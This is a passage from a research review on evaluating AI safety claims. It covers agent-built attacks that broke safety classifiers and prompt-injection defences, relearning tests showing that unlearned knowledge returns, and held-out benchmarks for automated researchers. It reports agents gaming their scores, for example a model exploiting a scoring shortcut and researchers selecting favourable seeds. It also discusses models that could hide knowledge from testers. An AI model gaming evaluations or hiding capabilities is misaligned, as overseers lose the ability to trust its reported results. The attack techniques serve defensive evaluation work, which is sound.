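| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Success against the simplified defences poorly predicted success against real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones.

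Carlini and colleagues also recorded where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running and obtained a gradient from 22. A single-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had tried an attack. Old software was a common obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

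The later failures are more relevant to tailoring. When a defence masked its gradient, following that gradient did not necessarily bring the agent any closer to an input the model would get wrong, and the agent never found the right repair. In one case it made up a gradient by adding up the pixel values. Athalye and colleagues had found ways round masking by hand in 2018.

These scores could overstate the agents' ability to tailor attacks. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers that the models may have seen in training, although supplying an attack paper directly did not improve the results much. Others can be broken with gradient-free attacks, which require little understanding of the code. For present-day agents, however, the scores are probably much too low, because they come from models released by mid-2025, and better coding agents can solve problems such as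 missing functions and broken installations. The tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March version, so a team that wants to know how well its own agent tailors attacks should rerun the benchmark rather than rely on the published figures.

### Claudini's research loop

More recently, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve the attack algorithm itself, in a loop that runs largely without people. At each turn, the agent studies earlier attack methods and its own results, then designs and codes a new method. An evaluation script runs the code and returns a score. The agent saves that version and starts again. One run produced 124 versions and another 189.

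The agent began with a library of 33 attack methods published between 2019 and 2026. Each searches for a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) that makes a model produce a chosen output. Many included tricks for particular uses, such as getting a model past the first word of a refusal. The researchers removed most of these tricks to compare the search methods themselves. The agent's best methods need the target's gradients, so the threat model is white-box.

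The score is a loss that measures how unlikely the model still finds the chosen output. For an output of *T* tokens,

loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum of log *p* over the tokens,

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each correct token when the earlier ones are in place. A loss of *L* means a typical probability of e^(−*L*) per token. At a loss of 0.12 that is about 89%, and at a loss of 2.12 it is about 12%.

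Every method had the same compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations, so the agent could not win by running for longer. The researchers estimated that a model with *N* parameters, reading and writing *n* tokens in total, needs 2*Nn* operations to compute an output and another 4*Nn* to compute the gradient. In the comparison on held-out outputs, each attack had 10^17 operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and, say, 50 tokens, that is enough for about 48,000 gradient calculations.

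They also tuned the older methods before comparing them with the agent's. For 25 of the older methods, a standard program called Optuna tried 100 combinations of settings. Tuning cut the average held-out loss of one leading method from 3.43 to 2.51. Without it, some of the agent's apparent advantage would have come from choosing better settings for its own methods.

### What the agents' attacks achieved

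Some of the runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether a request breaks a safety policy. The attack had to make the model classify dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. The best agent-written method succeeded on 80% of the test requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The best legitimate method from the first run reached only 40%, so a team that stopped after that run would have seen half the eventual success rate.

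In a separate run, the agent developed its methods without seeing a safety task, by trying to make a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, produce random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these methods to attack the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to separate trusted from untrusted text. For each of 50 ordinary instructions, they tried to make the model print a fixed word instead of following the instruction. The best methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. On the 8-billion-parameter version, two agents' best methods reached 92% and 84%.

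The agent had not studied Meta-SecAlign or adjusted its method to that model's training. Its algorithm used the model's gradients to find each attack, as it would have with any other model. The 100% result therefore shows what a better general-purpose attack can achieve, and is not evidence that an agent can work out what is wrong with a particular defence. The safeguard result comes closer to tailoring, because there the agent developed its method against the model it was trying to break.

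The 100% figure also depends on the threat model. The researchers worked directly with tokens and did not require that typing an attack as text would produce the same tokens. If it produces different ones, some of the attacks might fail. A defence claimed to resist attackers who can only write text on a web page needs to be tested against attackers under that restriction.

On held-out random outputs, the best agent-written methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, two of which the agent had never used. The best earlier method, after tuning, averaged 2.51. But earlier methods did better on two of the five models, including Llama 2 7B, where the best of them had a loss of 3.05 and the agent's best had 3.97. Anyone testing a defence should therefore run the older attacks as well as the agent's.

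The results also depended on the agent. On the random-output task with Qwen, the best earlier method had a loss of 1.70 during development, after automatic tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, reached 0.28. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06, excluding a version that exploited a shortcut in the scoring. GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, reached only 1.89, which was worse than the tuned earlier method.

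### Old ideas in new combinations

Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much the agents relied on the library. When they removed it and let the agent start from a single 2023 method, Claude's best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Without the library, Claude did worse than an earlier method with well-chosen settings. It could still have remembered other methods from its training, so it mainly lost working code that it could read, run and take apart.

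In the recorded runs, the agents mostly merged parts of published methods and then adjusted the settings. Most versions differed from an earlier one only in those settings. Claude's best method in the random-output run combined one paper's way of searching over blends of tokens with another's way of rescaling gradients. The most original ideas were ways to free a stuck search, such as changing a few tokens at random and resuming from the best point so far. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm.

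They regard this as a lower bound on what agents can do, and suggest that the set-up may have limited the agents. The agents had to run a whole attack to test an idea, whereas a human researcher would try out half-formed ideas and look closely at why they failed. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, found a similar pattern with attacks written in ordinary language. Their agent, also built on Claude Opus 4.6, edited a program that generates attacks, starting from nine known techniques. They gave it three levels of freedom in 30-cycle runs against GPT-4.1, and averaged the attack success rate over the last 13 cycles:

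| What the agent could change | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings, plus new written techniques | 64% |
| Anything in the attack program | 79% |

With full freedom, the agent wrote eight new ways of building an attack, each combining two or more of the original nine techniques. It also changed the program to choose an approach based on the type of harmful request. The best single cycles were much closer, at 83% for the agent that could add techniques and 85% for the one that could change anything. Full freedom seems to have helped mainly by keeping the search productive after the narrower search had run out of new variations. Producing the two sets of attacks that Gautam and colleagues planned to release cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

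Recombining existing techniques is often enough to break a defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with existing tools, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately used existing ideas for their attacks. But an agent that mainly recombines the techniques it has is least likely to find a weakness that none of them covers, and if it misses one, its report would look just like a report on a defence that works.

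### When the search finds nothing

Meta-SecAlign has faced enough different attackers to show how little a low attack success rate can mean. *CoDeL* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested it with the adaptive attacks from AutoDojo. The result falls between the static and the stronger adaptive ones:

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Static attacks in AgentDojo | 2% | Nasr and colleagues |
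| Adaptive attacks from AutoDojo | 19% | *CoDeL* |
| Best tuned earlier algorithm | 82% | Panfilov and colleagues |
| Search guided by a language model | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Best agent-written algorithms | 100% | Panfilov and colleagues |

The tasks and the attackers' access differ, so the exact gaps do not matter much. But the 19% came from an attack that adapts to the defence, so a reader could easily have taken it for a good estimate of the worst case. *CoDeL* reports that its defence limited the same attacks to an 8% success rate. That is an improvement against AutoDojo but weak evidence about stronger attackers, since AutoDojo also did poorly against a defence that other searches broke nearly every time.

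*APEX* (2026) handles the same problem better. It reports that AutoDojo's method, tried with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper leaves this out of its adaptive results because the method put so little pressure on the defence, rather than presenting it as a sign that the defence was strong. It also says that the finding applies only to that combination of attack and model.

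A failed attack is more informative when the same attack has succeeded elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. Because the testers had attacks that worked on two of the models, their failure on the other two is evidence that those models are harder to break. But every weakness they found was to a known class of attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how the two stronger models would fare against a new one.

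### Leaving the attack to an agent

An AAR can do a large part of this work alone. A machine can score the attack whenever success means a changed label, a chosen output or an action in a log. The target, budget, starting library and scoring code can be specified in advance, although the agent's method can't. Gautam and colleagues made the scoring code read-only and let their agent edit a single file. These restrictions also help with separation, but they don't stop an agent from raising its score without improving the attack, as some of the Claudini agents did.

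If the AAR finds an attack that works, it has refuted the safety result, even if the idea wasn't original. Someone only has to confirm that the attack stayed within the threat model and really succeeded. An AAR that finds nothing has shown only that one agent, with one library and budget, failed in the runs it made. Its report should give those details and the result of a positive control, in which the AAR runs the same search against a defence that others have already broken.

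Using several models as attackers widens the search, though perhaps not by as much as their number suggests. Jain and colleagues pooled the successes of three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best model found alone. Some of that gain must come from making three times as many attempts. In the Claudini experiments, Claude and Kimi worked separately and arrived at the same algorithm with slightly different settings. Two agents that have the same library and try to improve the same score may well try similar attacks, so if both fail, the second failure can add little evidence that the defence works.

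An AAR attacking its own defence has the advantage of knowing the design. Nasr and colleagues advise human authors to attack their own work for the same reason. But the AAR has probably already defended against the attacks it could think of. If it then searches for attacks with the same model and library, it will spend much of its effort on ones the defence was built to stop.

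## Relearning tests for claims that a model has forgotten something

Developers who report successful unlearning usually show that the model now does no better than guessing on questions about the removed subject. But a model can fail to give an answer that is still stored in its weights. Most unlearning methods train the model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted text. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make that text less likely. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Either method might remove the knowledge, or might only stop the model from using it to answer questions.

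Whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it matters most when developers release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further and may undo the block. In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model and checks whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns faster or more fully than the model could have learned it for the first time.

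### How the test works

By 2020, researchers were measuring how quickly unlearned models relearn, but they often retrained a model on the same facts they later tested. When the model could answer correctly again, it was hard to tell whether retraining had revived the old knowledge or taught it anew. Two papers from 2024 addressed this problem and gave the test its present form.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved it by splitting the facts:

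1. **Choose:** the tester picks facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. **Unlearn:** the developer applies the unlearning method to all of them.
3. **Split:** the tester divides the facts at random into a retraining part and a scoring part.
4. **Fine-tune:** the tester trains the unlearned model briefly on the retraining part.
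5. **Score:** the tester asks about the scoring part only.

Retraining a model on some of the facts it is claimed to have forgotten can undo a general tendency to withhold them, but it can't teach the model the other facts. If the retrained model correctly answers the scoring questions, which cover those other facts, the answers must already have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger also define what full removal would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

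I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U the unlearning method, Y the correct answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the scoring questions serve as an estimate.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using dated events, general exam questions and WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each experiment retrained the model on 628 questions and scored it on 157 other questions. The experiments tried six learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, with up to six passes over the data, and the best result was kept. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after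 the same retraining. On the dated events, much of the knowledge came back even when the unlearning had been strong enough to ruin the model's general performance.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave the attacker less information. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn text from the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it began to produce her name again. When the unlearning had been light, this kind of retraining recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time. In another experiment, they retrained models on general public articles related to WMDP's biology and security questions, after checking that the articles did not contain the answers. A judge model rated the models' responses from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearned versions averaged between 1 and 1.67 before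 retraining and between 5.08 and 5.2 afterward.

Hu and colleagues use the term "benign relearning" for bringing back unlearned content by retraining a model on data that looks harmless. In a small experiment, they taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The longest retraining brought "Mark" back in every trial if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but "Mark" never came back if the pair had appeared only once. This suggests that the unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them.

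### Controls

Retraining can raise a model's score without restoring any knowledge, so the test needs a comparison model that never had the knowledge. The tester gives this model the same fine-tuning and questions. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays, and the best score they could get was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

Keeping the best of many runs can produce a gap of that size by itself. Guessing on 157 four-choice questions gives 25% on average, but the best of 36 independent rounds of guessing would average about 32%. So the never-trained model needs the same search over settings as the unlearned one.

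Image classifiers provide the cleanest example, because they are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten pictures. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers unlearn 500 unusual pictures, such as atypical aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, about the same as for a classifier that had never seen them. They then fine-tuned both kinds of classifier on only the retained pictures. The classifier that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed near 50% on them, while classifiers unlearned with several well-known methods rose to nearly 100%. The result appeared only for unusual pictures. A classifier gets a typical aeroplane right whether or not it was in the training data, so accuracy on typical pictures can't be used to tell whether anything has been forgotten.

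Retraining a large language model from scratch without the data it is supposed to forget usually costs too much. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out, and released them all. For this subject, a tester can therefore apply an unlearning method to an unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control that was never trained on that text.

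A further control is to measure general ability before and after retraining, because unlearning sometimes damages a model so badly that any further training helps it. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning on school maths problems raised the WMDP biology score of a model unlearned with RMU from 28% to 70%, while its score on a general exam fell slightly, which looks like recovered knowledge. The biology score of a model unlearned with a different method rose from 26% to 54%, but its general score also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the retraining may simply have repaired the model.

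Testers also have to read some answers, because multiple-choice scoring often just compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, and a model that can only write gibberish may still score well. The same experimenter read explanations from two of the models for answers they had recovered after an edit to their internal activity. The reasoning seemed to support the chosen answer in only 40% and 47% of cases, and a smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. But even for answers the models had never lost, the rates were only 63% and 60%. Unlearning had therefore caused much of the incoherence, and judging the recovery by the 40% and 47% alone would overstate how much of it was false.

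The questions can also give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. The result can also depend on the form of the question. After retraining a model unlearned with RMU, Hu and colleagues could recover its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the subject.

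### A worked example

Suppose a team reports that its model has forgotten a subject. A tester runs the relearning test with 200 four-choice scoring questions. These accuracies are invented:

| Invented example | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 75% |
| Unlearned model | 27% | 63% |
| Never-trained model | 26% | 30% |

Before retraining, the unlearned model scores almost the same as a model that never knew the subject. After retraining, it scores 33 points higher than the other model, and with 200 questions chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points. If its score on a general exam stayed at about 60% throughout, the gap did not arise because retraining repaired general damage to the model. If a sample of the answers also reads sensibly, the claim that the model has forgotten the subject is false.

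The share of the knowledge recovered is

(63 − 30) / (75 − 30) ≈ 73%.

Deeb and Roger divide the two accuracies without first subtracting the control accuracy, which here gives 63/75 = 84%. On their measure, even the never-trained model would score 30/75 = 40%, so a score well above zero does not by itself show that knowledge remained.

If the unlearned model had finished at 33%, the test would have found no sign of remaining knowledge. If the never-trained model had reached 60%, the retraining facts would have revealed the scoring facts or made them easy to guess, and the tester would need a new split.

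A result of 33% would still leave open whether the test was strong enough to detect remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger built a positive control to check this. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning that changed only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. Accuracy was 98% after teaching and 35% after unlearning, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

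### Choosing the retraining data

After 2024, researchers tried to work out which harmless data brings knowledge back. An earlier benchmark had concluded that data on a related topic works best. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with the comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass over a larger set meant more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless filler text did about as well as text about the characters.

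They then tested whether sentence form matters more than topic. The model had to forget the full names of some fictional authors. One retraining set contained questions about other facts, such as where those same authors were born. The other contained requests for full names in the same wording, but for different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, however long it lasted, while retraining on questions with the same wording recovered names within a few steps.

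Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and affected the names that follow it much less. Retraining on the phrase restores it, and the names come back too. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, retraining on questions in the original wording recovered no names after 50 unlearning steps. However, an attacker who knew of the defence could also vary the wording.

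A tester who retrains only on text about the right subject could therefore conclude that a model has forgotten facts when it has only lost one way of phrasing them. Deeb and Roger's split largely avoids this because the retraining and scoring questions share a format, but its results can depend on how the model learned the facts. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, two of their three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, compared with at least 88% for facts from the model's original training. Invented facts make it easy to find a control that was never trained on them, but they can make an unlearning method look much better than it is.

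### When a small change reverses the verdict

A single relearning run is weak evidence of forgetting, because its result can depend on the learning rate. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) ran its main test at a rate of 0.00001, then repeated it at a tenth of that. The scores hardly moved for any of the models at the lower rate, so anyone who had tried only that rate would have concluded that they all resisted relearning. The best rate also depends on the retraining data. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on harmful material worked best at rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, and retraining on benign material at rates about ten times lower.

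The random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the training examples, can matter just as much. *Representation Noising* (2024) proposed a defence that turns a model's internal response to harmful questions into noise, so that no useful information is left for fine-tuning to use. According to its appendix, the defence held through three passes over the attacker's data with one seed, but failed after one pass with another seed at the same learning rate. The main results all used one standard seed.

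Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined Representation Noising and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. For Representation Noising, they used the released model and the original code, and their only change was to shuffle the attacker's data, which the original code never did. Trying a few random seeds was enough to make both defences fail. Small changes to the training software, the settings or the wording of the test questions could also weaken them.

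*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, confirmed part of this in a revision. TAR resisted consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 the result varied with the order of the data. The revision also disclosed that the first release had tested TAR only on data orders already used in its training, which partly explains the good result.

Image unlearning results are no more consistent across seeds. *SUPREME* (2026) compared unlearned classifiers with retrained ones over ten seeds. For one method, the gap in accuracy on the forgotten pictures averaged 49 points, with a standard deviation of 34. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) adds that repeats of the unlearning step have to start from different trained models, because some methods give the same result every time they start from the same one.

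How to combine the runs depends on the claim. If a paper claims that knowledge is gone, or that no attacker within a given budget can recover it, one sound recovery refutes the claim, whatever the average. A comparison between two methods needs averages, with both methods tested under the same conditions. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, gave every model the same 64 steps on the same share of the forgotten data, and measured recovery as a fraction of the distance back to the original model. Its proposed addition to one unlearning method reduced average recovery over the run by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a reduction for all three seeds.

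### Methods said to resist relearning

Among reported methods, models resist relearning most strongly when they were never taught the material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered roughly 8% to 9% of documents out of the training data for their strictest model and found no loss of unrelated abilities. They attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the biology text itself for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models stayed well behind the unfiltered one, whereas earlier methods that alter a model after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Two of the four attack runs changed all the weights, and the other two used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small added set of weights. All four used the same learning rate, so a search over more settings might find a stronger attack.

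Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) seeks a similar benefit for a model that already has the knowledge. Developers first apply unlearning to that model, then train a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that the first model holds but never expresses is unlikely to reach the second. The new models relearned much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the tests ran for up to 500 steps on models with up to 500 million parameters, so the method is promising but far less tested than filtering.

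| Approach | Largest models in these tests | Fine-tuning budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion parameters | 1,000 steps | Consistent to 500 steps, then dependent on data order |
| Distillation after unlearning | 500 million parameters | 500 steps | Much slower relearning |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps | Strong resistance in all four runs |

Siddiqui and colleagues found a related pattern in image classifiers. Forgetting was easy to reverse when a method left the weights close to the original ones, and harder when it moved them further away. They built new methods on this principle, such as adding noise to every weight and then retraining on the retained pictures. These were the hardest to reverse, but they also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures the most.

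Other defences try to slow relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) train a model so that small changes to its weights barely improve its performance on harmful data. This makes the gradient small, so each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little. The method could be useful against an attacker with a limited budget, but it interferes with relearning tests because it can slow recovery whether or not the knowledge is still there. Gradient masking interferes with attacks on image classifiers in much the same way. Nguyen and colleagues averaged their relearning results for this method over three seeds, but used only one seed for their tests on openly released models.

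A paper on a defence like this should claim that recovery takes at least a certain amount of work, not that the model has forgotten. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, shows how much the result depends on how strong the attack is. It ran automated searches over 40 attack settings. Against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, one tuned defence cut the harmfulness score after fine-tuning from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. No defence in the set withstood the full-strength attacks.

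### Does modest effort expose weak unlearning?

Fabien Roger has argued that fine-tuning gives an attacker an unusually large advantage. It achieves a lot with little effort and is hard for developers to block in all its forms, whereas attacking a chatbot with prompts may take patience and ingenuity, and developers can patch the prompts that work. Roger expects attempts to make models resist fine-tuning to fail against an attacker with full access and decent resources. If he is right, a relearning test with a reasonable search over settings should expose most unlearning that only hides knowledge. An AAR would be very well suited to running such tests, because it can search settings easily and would rarely need a new idea.

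Much of the evidence supports this. Training on school maths problems, retained pictures or filler text brought knowledge back, and none of these required understanding the unlearning method. Representation Noising and TAR were built to resist fine-tuning, but a new random seed was enough to break them. Deeb and Roger also got past Representation Noising by trying more learning rates and more passes over the data. Filtering and distillation held up best, and they leave little or nothing to recover, as we would expect if the argument is right.

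The clearest difficulty for an AAR is choosing the retraining data. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, a sensible choice recovered nothing, while a less obvious one worked almost at once. An AAR that knew only the 2024 papers might have chosen the wrong set, but now that the result is published, it can try matching the wording as one more setting. Hu and colleagues met a different obstacle with RMU, which alters particular layers. Retraining worked even when they didn't use knowledge of which layers had been altered, but it worked much better when they did. An AAR testing its own method would have that knowledge.

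LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects a model's internal activity at one layer towards "I don't know" answers. It withstood several white-box attacks in its original evaluation. A re-test used less standard attacks on Llama 2 7B, with facts from invented legal contracts. Before any retraining, the unlearned model answered about 5% of the questions correctly when asked once, and about 30% correctly at least once in 16 tries. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the correct text then raised single-try accuracy to 60%. Shifting the internal activity back, without access to the original model, recovered 45%.

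These results refute the claim that LUNAR had removed the facts, but they don't show that an ordinary relearning test would have missed them. The reinforcement learning also needs a control, because the reward indicates which guesses are right and so could teach some answers to a model that was never trained on the facts. Asking each question many times before concluding that the answer is gone is probably the most useful lesson for a tester, and the easiest to apply.

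A model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR with simple methods that involve no fine-tuning, and attack success rates ranged from 9% to 62% depending on the method and the test set. People have also recovered unlearned knowledge through conversation alone. A relearning test can refute the claim that knowledge is gone, but a model that passes should still be tested with the attacks that fit its threat model.

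Roger's argument also assumes that developers will keep failing to make models resist fine-tuning. If they succeeded, Roger notes, a model could hide knowledge behind a password and reveal nothing to a tester who fine-tuned it without the password. The model would pass the relearning test even though it still had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger describe a less contrived possibility, in which a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts doesn't help uncover the rest. An AAR could produce either outcome without anyone intending it by hill-climbing on a relearning test, which means repeatedly changing its method and keeping the changes that raise the score.

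### What an automated researcher can run alone

An AAR can run most of this test without help, because the facts, the split, the learning-rate range, the number of seeds and the step budget can be specified in advance and a program can score the answers. Deeb and Roger's version needs only a few hundred questions and some short training runs. The never-trained control takes the most compute, but an AAR can often avoid training one by using the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. If it uses invented facts instead, it should also report results on facts from the model's original training.

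Keeping the test separate from the AAR takes more care, as the first release of TAR showed, because the AAR has to see the facts it is trying to remove. A separate process can choose the data split, seeds and question wording after the AAR has frozen its method, and can keep the AAR from training against those settings. That process should also run the test on the positive control and sample the free-text answers. A person or a judge model with known error rates then has to read the sample, since the scoring program can't distinguish a recovered fact from a lucky multiple-choice guess.

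Finding an attack that works is less of a problem for an AAR here than when it attacks a defence, because most of the successful recoveries came from ordinary training with different data or settings. If an AAR recovers nothing, it can claim that the model resists relearning up to the budget it tried, but it would need evidence from other kinds of attack before claiming that the model has forgotten.

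## Held-out benchmarks and tests on unfamiliar data

An automated researcher that keeps adjusting a method to score better on one test may end up with a method that does nothing except pass that test. The usual check is a held-out benchmark, which neither the method nor its developer could see or optimise against. If a training method reduces deception on the benchmarks its developer used but not on a held-out one, the claim that it makes models less deceptive is false, or at least much too broad.

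### How to build a held-out test

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and measure the chosen version on the test set. The test score is a fair estimate only if nobody used the test set to make a choice.

For a safety result, the procedure is:

1. **Choose:** someone other than the developer picks the test data and writes down which result would refute the claim.
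2. **Hide:** that person stores the data where the developer can't read it.
3. **Freeze:** the developer hands over a final method and says how many versions came before it.
4. **Score:** a separate program tests the trained model and the untrained one on the same data.
5. **Retire:** if the developer changes the method after seeing the score, the next test needs new data.

The levels of testing below run roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how much the test data differs from the development data. They include examples from two studies of AARs that Anthropic published in 2026.

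| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Only the individual questions | More chat replies from the same datasets |
| Shifted distribution | The source or difficulty of the questions | Harder programming problems |
| New benchmark for the same failure | The dataset, and often the format or scoring | An agent that uses tools, after tuning on plain text |
| New domain | The subject | Mathematics, for a method developed on chat |
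| Larger model | The model that the method trains | 9 billion parameters instead of 2 billion |
| Production use | The scale, data and training software | Claude Sonnet 4 |

Passing at one level doesn't guarantee passing at the levels above it in the table. For example, a larger model tested on the old benchmark can still benefit from its quirks. A failure refutes only claims that cover the conditions where the method failed. If a method works on chat and fails on code, the claim that it works on chat still stands.

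### Nine agents on one problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave their AARs the weak-to-strong problem, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn the task without any ground-truth labels.

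The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%. The PGR is then 15/20 = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The measure also magnifies small differences, since each point of accuracy in this example is worth 0.05.

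Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine AARs, built on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days while sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97, which means their student was almost as good as one trained on correct labels.

The test data covered the two lowest levels in the table. Some came from the datasets used for training and some from two other collections of chat replies. But the AARs could submit without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an AAR trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high an estimate for new chat data.

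The researchers next tested two of the best methods on mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It depended on the strong model's answers before any training, and these were much poorer for code. Both methods had excellent scores on chat, but those scores did not show which one would transfer.

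One method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, showed no clear gain at production scale. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from the strong model's own preferences. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training software and data about which replies people find helpful. The held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so the result is weak evidence that the method can't work at this scale, but it also gives no support for claiming that the method does.

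### Shortcuts that survive a change of data

Researchers often catch shortcuts by testing a model on shifted data, which differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on a cow on a beach. But in the weak-to-strong experiment, some shortcuts worked just as well on the shifted data.

The mathematics task was to judge whether an answer was correct. For the shifted test, Wen and colleagues switched to problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. An AAR had noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the code task, the shifted test used harder problems. The solutions came from several language models, and an AAR worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models' solutions were more often correct.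 High-scoring methods that exploited patterns like these also did well on the shifted data.

This probably happened because the shift changed the problems but left the rest of the data mostly the same. A popular answer can be a good guess on hard problems as well as easy ones, and a model that writes better code than other models on easy problems may also do so on hard ones. The researchers had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone could not predict correctness, but they had not foreseen these other shortcuts.

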